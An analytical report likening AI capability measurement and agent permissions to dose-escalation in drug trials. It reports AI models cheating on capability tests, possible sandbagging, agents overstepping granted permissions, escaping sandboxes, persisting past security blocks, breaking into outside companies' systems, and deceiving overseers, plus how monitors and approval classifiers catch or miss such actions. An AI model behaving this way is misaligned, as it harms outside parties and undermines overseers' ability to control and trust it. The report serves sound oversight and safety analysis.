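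Human time is an intuitive unit, but it introduces errors. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as about 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers, and that the tasks are unlike real work because software scores them automatically and mistakes rarely have consequences.

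### A reading beyond the range

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a time horizon, because the result depended almost entirely on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks it used code concealed in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

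| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

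A laboratory that measures drug concentrations calibrates its equipment with samples of known strength, and a reading above the strongest sample is a guess about how the curve continues. METR's estimates have the same problem when a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, which are few, because little data then constrains the fitted curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs hard tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper bound on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66.

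A laboratory can dilute a sample that is too strong to measure and test it again. The nearest equivalent for a model is to require a higher success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the task set runs out only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. Requiring a higher rate keeps the measurement usable for longer, but the result then measures reliability. If someone can attempt a dangerous task many times, a model that succeeds half the time may be dangerous enough, so the 80% measurement would be the wrong one to use.

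METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where a program could not check the answer. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

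### Combined indices

A combined index puts the results of many tests on one scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is the best known. Not every model takes every test, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together from the pattern of scores, much as an examination board can compare pupils who sat different papers. Combining tests reduces the effect of any one weak or saturated test.

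Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Both figures appear in an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and about every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

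An index also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic keeps its own version, and METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. An index of public models is therefore a poor guide to the strongest models that a company's own staff may already be using. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

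### Test scores and work inside the companies

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at real research tasks, which gives an independent check on capability tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents' 50% horizon on the company's own work was around two to four hours at best, while the best models' horizon in METR's tests was about a working week.

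Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He finds about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from Epoch's index were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, whereas an expert in that field might need only a tenth of the time. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully.

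OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which would distort the trend. Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Assessing a particular danger requires the success rate for the skills it involves, because an average over all research work can be far too low or too high.

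### Why readings come out too low

Every capability measure except log-perplexity depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Assessors choose a skill that could contribute to serious harm, write tasks that stand in for it, give the model tools and instructions, let it make several attempts, and compare the results with human performance or a preset level. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software.

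Each of those items addresses a way of underestimating a model. A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero, even if it could easily have answered. A model without suitable tools fails tasks it could do with them. Short reasoning also lowers the score. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives an example from another combined index, published by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that index at its highest effort setting, but at the next setting down it ties with its rivals at 62.

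The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. A user who can recognise success and tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once.

The concentration of a drug in the blood rises and falls after each dose, so a sample taken an hour before the peak makes exposure look lower than it was. Pharmacologists therefore take samples at many times. Assessors of an AI system can similarly vary the tools, prompts and effort and report the highest score, but they cannot be sure they have measured its full capability, because someone may find a better method after release.

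Capability tests have a complication that blood samples don't, because a model might score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and Mowshowitz warns of sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra. Even without sandbagging, METR's standard rule can make a reading too low, because it counts a task on which the model cheated as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR notes that how much a model cheats can depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

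Underestimating a model's capability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because an underestimate can allow scaling to continue when it should stop. A developer can compensate by setting the capability level that triggers action well below the level it considers dangerous. The size of that margin depends on how much more capability others might get out of the same model, which the developer can only guess.

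### Thresholds as exposure caps

Companies use capability thresholds to turn these readings into decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels in each area it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns significant help with making known types of chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with new types that could do far greater damage.

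These capability thresholds differ from dose-limiting toxicities, though both can delay the next step. A dose-limiting toxicity is harm that a patient has already suffered, whereas a developer can cross a capability threshold before anyone is harmed. When METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, it was judging whether the model would enable fully automated AI research.

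The closer clinical equivalent is an exposure cap. The European Medicines Agency expects a trial plan to name a maximum exposure that investigators may not exceed without a formal amendment, even if volunteers tolerate the drug well. Investigators set the cap largely from animal studies. If dogs had seizures at a certain blood concentration, investigators might keep people far below it, because a seizure may come without any milder symptom first. Severe AI harms may also come without milder ones first. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause no minor accidents beforehand, so the first harmful event could be the severe one.

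An exposure cap is based on data from animals that became ill at a known concentration. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so companies set their thresholds by reasoning about who might misuse a model and what those people currently lack. These thresholds could be much too high or too low. The cap is also a firm limit for a volunteer, whereas a developer whose model reaches the High threshold may generally release it with stronger safeguards. This is more like giving the higher dose with an antidote at hand, and its safety depends on how reliable the safeguards are.

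Uncertain measurements also make it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which Naam describes as the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Someone who counted only AI's share, or who preferred the low end of the range, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

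For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied less on its own measurement than on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a sensible way to judge another model in a series, but it would give little warning of a model that departed from the trend, which is when a threshold is most needed.

### Capability and the five tests

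The first requirement for a dose variable is that researchers can set it in advance, and capability doesn't meet it. A developer can't choose a 40-hour time horizon and then train a model to match. Log-perplexity comes closest, because developers can track it and save copies of the model during training, so they could plan to pause at 0.75 and test before continuing. Similarly, investigators in the trial that combined pazopanib with radioactive iodine set each step of the iodine by the radiation that blood and marrow would absorb. Developers can't do this with time horizons and indices, because testers can measure them properly only after the later stages of training, with an agent built around the model.

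Log-perplexity is also easier to reproduce than time horizon. Two teams with the same base model and text should calculate the same log-perplexity, whereas METR obtained three very different horizons for one model from the same attempts. A developer could use log-perplexity to decide when to pause and time horizons to assess the model during the pause, though neither gives a precise estimate of danger.

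Small steps are possible in principle, because testers can examine every saved copy of a model. In practice, the steps between tests are much larger than those in a trial. Anthropic schedules its main safety reports three to six months apart, and if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Holding each step to a 33% increase, as a cancer trial does in its later stages, would require a new round of tests about every six weeks. Named levels are coarser still, because a model can improve for many months between High and Critical, and a rule based only on levels would treat all of that improvement as one step.

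As with compute, a developer that keeps the weights private can return users to an older model. It can also keep the new model and restrict its reasoning effort and tools within hours, which resembles reducing a patient's dose of the same drug.

The most important requirement, that harm rises with the dose, is more plausible for capability than for compute. METR thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment, so they would mostly be unable to cause such a catastrophe even if they tried. If so, more capable models bring more risk, at least until capability is no longer what limits it. But test scores are only loosely linked to harm. The work inside OpenAI and Google shows that a large gain on tests can be a smaller gain in use, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reflected the model's tendencies, which capability scores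 don't measure.

The link could also become harder to see as capability grows. METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol because its misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. METR said it could become more worried about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If later models did hide their misbehaviour, testers would see fewer problems at each higher dose, as if a drug became safer as the dose rose.

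## Permissions and autonomy as the dose for AI agents

A developer can raise the risk from a finished model without changing the model, by letting it do more. A model that only answers questions needs a person to act on its answers, but the same model connected to a payment account can spend money itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designs it to work without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a decision separate from capability, because even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

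### A ladder of permissions

The table lists increasing levels of permission for one model, an agent that handles complaints for an online shop. Each level includes the permissions of the levels below it.

| Rung | What the shop's agent does | Harm that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Drafts replies for the owner to send | The owner follows bad advice |
| Reads files | Looks up orders and addresses | A draft contains another customer's details |
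| Writes files in an isolated environment | Corrects a copy of the order database | The owner copies a mistake into the real one |
| Reaches the internet | Checks parcels on courier websites | Customer data leaves the shop |
| Holds real credentials | Issues refunds and emails customers | Money goes to the wrong people |
| Runs unattended for hours | Works through the night's complaints | The agent repeats a mistake until morning |
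| Directs other agents | Divides the complaints among 20 copies | All the copies make the mistake at once |

At the lower permission levels, the owner can catch an agent's mistake before it reaches a customer. That protection weakens once the agent can reach the internet. Real products offer similar choices. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, could approve each command and file change, confine the agent's tools to a sandbox (an isolated environment), or switch off all approval prompts.

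There is little evidence about the top rung. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' reports of agents that failed them. It counts 42 reports (0.6%) of agents exceeding their authority when they passed work to other agents, for example by giving them excessive permissions, and 498 (7.5%) of agents going beyond the intended task. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often each failure happens, and few of the users may have had agents that direct others.

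### Tools, running time and copies

The ladder mixes three quantities. Most rungs add tools, but running unattended instead lengthens the time between human checks, and directing other agents increases the number of copies at work. Feng and colleagues make part of this distinction by separating autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that does sums all day without supervision, but can only use a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency.

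An agent's tools largely determine how much damage one bad action can do, while its running time and the number of copies determine how many actions go unchecked. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds and one action in 10,000 is harmful. In 45 minutes it takes 270 actions, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 2.7%. In eight hours it takes 2,880, and the chance is 25%. Twenty copies working for eight hours take 57,600 actions, about six of them harmful on average. Because the copies share the same weaknesses, those failures would probably be clustered, with few or none on many nights and a large number on an occasional night.

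Running more copies of an agent leaves less human attention for each. If 20 copies each ask for approval every five minutes, their supervisor gets a request every 15 seconds on average. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes human review as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or multiply in parallel.

### Published levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. To illustrate them, they ask the same agent at every level for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

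| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises articles while the user plans and runs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and leads the work, and asks for the user's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Involves the user only to clear obstacles, such as a login page, or to approve important actions |
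| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision, while the user can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles and to the levels of driving automation. It adopts the five user roles and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a scale from 0 to 5, on which an agent at level 3 decides when to hand control back to a person. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels by how authority is divided between people and AI.

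*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of these schemes and reports that they include fully autonomous agents, but that no such agents operate yet. Whether that is true depends on the definition of full autonomy, because a user who turns off every permission prompt and leaves the room comes close to level 5.

These levels rank agents but don't measure the distance between them, so nobody can say whether moving from level 3 to level 4 is a 33% increase or a tenfold one. They also mostly describe the user's involvement. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, the unsupervised calculator could be at level 5 while an agent that asks permission for each bank transfer is at level 4, although the bank agent could do far more damage.

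Another measure of dose is how open-ended the task is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI's progress with that of an employee who first fixes a specific button, later investigates why a network is slow, and eventually decides what the team should build. An agent could move through all three kinds of work with the same tools and supervision.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would submit evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and an outside body would test it. A developer that added tools might need a new certificate, much as investigators need a formal amendment to exceed an exposure cap.

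Testers would find an agent's level by letting it attempt tasks alone, then adding human help until it succeeded often enough. This measures the least help the agent needs, and therefore how much autonomy it can use, but it is weak evidence of how much is safe. An agent that finishes every task unaided could still delete something important along the way.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly through several model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

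Users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch and step in. That is plausible, but an interruption only shows that someone was watching that turn, so the data can't show whether anyone was watching the roughly 91% of turns that weren't interrupted.

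Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from software its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review inside its customers' own systems. It also could not reliably group the calls into sessions, so the study does not show how many copies its customers ran at once.

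Consumers say they are more cautious than the experienced programmers. In a survey by Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI handle routine tasks, or make final decisions and act for them (Help Net Security, *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, 2026). For most uses, over half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. These answers don't predict behaviour well, because people can start approving actions by reflex.

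### Whether harm rises as human checks fall

If autonomy acts like a dose, giving the same model more of it should cause more harm. The most direct evidence comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four programming agents on ordinary requests and looked for damaging actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, the user asked for a folder to be tidied, and three of the four agents deleted the only copy of the passwords to a live system. Across about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, the agent that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. The three more permissive agents did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent.

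This is close to a dose-response result, although the four products differ in more than how often they ask. Instructions also mattered. When Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph stating what the user had consented to, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1% on matched scenarios.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting that replaces approval prompts with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Users had been approving 97% of prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a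 session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people who chose auto mode may have worked differently from those who didn't. The testers also had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects. The programmer and blogger Willison notes that the classifier would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

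The two results are compatible if dose means the number of actions taken without an effective check. A person who approves everything adds very little checking. By Anthropic's figures, human reviewers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. But auto mode also allows longer runs, and if an agent attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, the benefit would disappear. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

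### Permissions and the five tests

Permissions are easy to set in advance because a developer or user chooses them before the agent starts. But the developer doesn't fully control them, since users can grant more than the default. A quarter of Claude Code sessions began without manual approval, so a company that planned a trial around manual approval would have been wrong about those sessions.

Measuring the dose is harder because no unit combines an agent's tools, the length of its runs and the number of its copies, though each is easy to measure on its own. For example, it isn't obvious whether an agent with internet access and no passwords has received a larger dose than one with passwords and no internet access.

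Developers can expand an agent's permissions in small steps. An agent that checks a delivery needs access only to shipping information, and changing the address can require a separate permission that expires after the task. Developers can increase running time in even smaller steps. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes about ten steps if each is a 33% increase, as in a cancer trial.

The clearest advantage of permissions is that a developer can lower the dose within minutes by cancelling passwords or ending sessions, much as a doctor can stop an infusion. No other AI dose is as quick to reduce, provided the developer still controls the system. Stopping an agent may require someone other than the user. Some incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) ended only after intervention from outside the conversation between user and agent, in some cases after the user had tried and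 failed to redirect the agent.

### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes lowering this dose. An internal model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had put it through its usual tests and given it to staff for limited, monitored use, where it behaved in ways the tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

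In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model got past the limits of its sandbox to make one. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI noted that each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved.

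OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to improve. A new monitor reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could pause a session and alert the user, who then decided whether to continue. Staff also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. These included exploring other machines under the user's account without a good reason and trying unsuccessfully to enter colleagues' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access, and its July account, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

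In dosing terms, this was a pause followed by a smaller dose. The model could still work for a long time, but the monitor shortened how long it could run without an effective check. OpenAI published no figures for the length of sessions or the number of staff involved, so outsiders can't tell how much smaller the dose was. OpenAI also retrained the model during the pause, which is like changing the drug while lowering the dose, so the better behaviour afterwards could have come from either change.

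Investigators who restarted a trial on their own authority would have needed conditions set in advance, and OpenAI described none. The replays were also weak evidence because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the model might not attempt the same unwanted action again.

The case also shows the limit of comparing permissions with an infusion. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen its method, and six later records cite it. Sharing a training technique did little obvious harm, but if the model had published customer data, closing the submission just as quickly would have helped much less.

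### Granted and actual permissions

The most serious objection to using permissions as the dose is that an agent can exceed what it was granted, doing something its software allows but its user did not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of this kind and left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Agents took at least one such action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same whether the models reasoned a little or a lot.

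Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than those that did not (14.0% against 21.6%), though they may have been more careful in general. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs of programming agents. Both sets of tasks were designed to provoke overstepping, so everyday rates are probably lower.

A developer can allow for this by counting everything the software permits as part of the dose, whatever the instructions say. That doesn't help when the agent gets past the software's limits, as OpenAI's model did. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The list of granted permissions then understates the dose, as the amount of I-Dox given understated patients' exposure.

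Isolation and logging let a developer compare the access it granted with what the agent tried to reach, as a doctor compares a dose with a blood sample. If every route out of the agent's environment passes through a point that the developer controls and records, each attempt to go further is logged. The record has to be complete. Qu and colleagues logged the agents' use of internal tools as well as their typed commands, because the agents could read and edit files without typing a command.

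This reply works better for a laboratory's own tests than for ordinary companies. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action their agents take. Even in a laboratory, the measurement depends on barriers that an agent may get through without leaving a record. A cautious developer would therefore also consider what the agent could reach if it got through. Two agents with identical permissions have different potential doses if one could reach invented customer records and the other could reach real ones.

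## Which AI failures should halt a scale-up

Before a cancer trial begins, investigators define which harms will count against raising the dose. AI developers have no shared definition of the failures that should count against scaling up. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard even for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. The trial definition is a useful starting point because it lets two people agree on whether the same event counts.

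### How a trial plan defines a dose-limiting toxicity

*Carboplatin, gemcitabine, and mifepristone for advanced breast and recurrent/persistent epithelial ovarian cancer* gives a typical definition of dose-limiting toxicity. With some exceptions, a harm counted if it reached grade 3 or higher, appeared in the first cycle of treatment, was at least possibly related to the study drugs and lasted more than 72 hours.

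The grades come from the US National Cancer Institute's Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a catalogue that defines up to five levels for each kind of harm, from mild (1) through severe (3) and life-threatening (4) to death (5). Two hospitals that use it should grade the same bout of vomiting the same way.

In *Improving the Odds in Advanced Breast Cancer With Combination Immunotherapy*, an event counts if a link to the treatment is possible, probable or definite and the cancer does not explain it. Investigators do not have to prove that the drug caused the harm. Seriously ill patients have symptoms for many reasons, so requiring proof would let investigators excuse almost anything. The time limit, usually three or four weeks, lets them decide on the next dose without waiting indefinitely.

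Most exceptions are for harms that doctors know how to treat, such as severe nausea that settles within three days. The list can also be stricter than the general rule. *PR-104 a bioreductive pre-prodrug combined with gemcitabine or docetaxel* counted even grade 2 damage to the nervous system if it lasted a week.

Investigators decide in advance which harms count against a dose because they might otherwise redefine a harm after seeing it, when they have a reason to want the next dose. They can still change the list openly. *Phase I study of vemurafenib in children* first counted every drug-related harm of grade 3 or 4 outside the blood. The investigators later amended the plan to leave out grade 3 rash, diarrhoea and a few other effects that eased within seven days of treatment, because the manufacturer's other trials had shown that doctors could manage them.

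### A definition for AI

An AI version could define a dose-limiting event as an unauthorised action that reaches grade 3 on the scale below, happens within the observation window, and was at least possibly caused by the model's own behaviour. An event would be excluded if it were on a list of exceptions that the developer published before the step began. A grade 2 event would also count as dose-limiting if the model hid it from the people overseeing it.

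| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless deviation | An agent edits a file the user did not mention, and reports it |
| 2 | Unauthorised action inside a test or the developer's own systems | An agent reads the hidden answers to its task |
| 3 | Unauthorised action on an outsider's system, with little damage | An agent logs in to a company's server with a guessed password |
| 4 | Serious harm to an outside party | An agent steals private data or shuts down a service |
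| 5 | Serious harm that nobody can undo | An agent causes deaths, or copies itself to machines that nobody can find |

Grade 3 requires less damage here than in a cancer trial because the server's owner never agreed to take part and gains nothing from the test.

The rule about hidden actions resembles the stricter limits on nerve damage in dose-escalation trials. A model that gives a false account of its work makes all the other evidence about it less reliable, so a small deception matters more than a small mistake.

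METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead grades severity by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It covers 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and rates each on four-tier scales for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, though METR cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not report.

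METR's tiers describe how hard a model would be to control, whereas the scale above describes the harm done to other people. An agent that skilfully hid a trivial shortcut would score high on METR's tiers but cause no harm. A developer needs both measures, because harmless deception may be the only warning it gets before a model deceives in a way that hurts people.

The list of exceptions needs more care in AI than in medicine. *Phase I/II trial of cilengitide with cetuximab, cisplatin and 5-fluorouracil* excluded the harms expected from the established drugs that patients took alongside the new one. An AI developer might similarly want to exclude failures that its previous model also showed. But patients agree to the known side effects of chemotherapy, while companies have not agreed to tolerate a usual number of break-ins. A fair exception would be something like an agent following a broken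 link to a public web page it was not told to visit.

A fixed list also can't anticipate every failure. Few developers would have listed agents turning a software library into a message board, as OpenAI's agents did in May. *Phase 1 trial of olaratumab monotherapy and in combination with chemotherapy* allowed for this by also counting any other significant toxicity that the lead investigator and the sponsor considered dose-limiting. A developer could adopt the same clause, but it would then be judging its own product. The cilengitide trial left decisions on severe harms to a safety monitoring committee, which is the better model for a company under commercial pressure.

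Without a definition, the label a company chooses for a failure can determine how it responds. OpenAI put the Hugging Face attack through its usual process for security incidents and disclosed it the next day. SiliconANGLE reports that when OpenAI's agents posted on an outside wiki, the company saw this as another instance of misalignment it had already documented and did not treat it the same way. Both incidents would count on the scale above because they are unauthorised actions on an outsider's system.

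### Grading the events of 2026

The table applies the scale to the main incidents. The cause is sometimes disputed, and the grades depend on what the companies have disclosed.

| Event | Outsiders affected | Grade | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal | 4 | Both model and test setup |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Three unnamed organisations | 3 or 4 | Test setup, with the model's share unclear |
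| Google's Gemini enters three companies | Three companies | 3 | Probably both |
| Meta's Muse hacks a company | One company | 3 | Test setup, on Meta's account |
| OpenAI model attacks a real website by mistake | The website's owner | 3 | Test setup |
| OpenAI model takes hospital data from a government site | A government body | 3 | Both |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives users and exceeds its scope | None known | 2 | Model |

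The Hugging Face attack took place during a test called ExploitGym, in which agents break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated reached the internet through an internal server for installing software, then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data, and collected credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, California's complaint against OpenAI puts the attack at about 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days, followed by two weeks of work for Hugging Face's security team. The stolen data and the long clean-up make this grade 4. Grade 5 is arguable because agents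 copied some private test data into a public dataset and nobody can be sure who saw it, but the amount appears to have been small.

OpenAI blames both its models and its safeguards, and the evidence supports this. On 5 July, before the attack, its security team found that agents had overloaded the software server. The team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Doctors use similar evidence when a reaction fades after they stop a drug and returns with the next dose. Here the behaviour came back after staff repaired the setup, which points to the model.

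Other evidence suggests that the setup contributed. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents in the same conditions read the board, judged the activity unethical and took no part, so neither the model nor the setup made an attack inevitable for any single agent.

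Anthropic found its models' three break-ins when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs, and it has not named the organisations affected, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the evaluations had been misconfigured and that a malicious package Claude Mythos 5 had placed in a public software library ran on 15 systems. That brings at least one case close to grade 4. The models deserve less blame if they thought their targets were part of the exercise, because even a well-behaved model will attack what it finds if testers tell it that everything it can reach is simulated.

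The clearest case of a faulty setup involved OpenAI's models and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. OpenAI explains that the fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website, believing it was part of the simulation. KTVU reports that Meta's Muse model also got online through a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular and then hacked another company.

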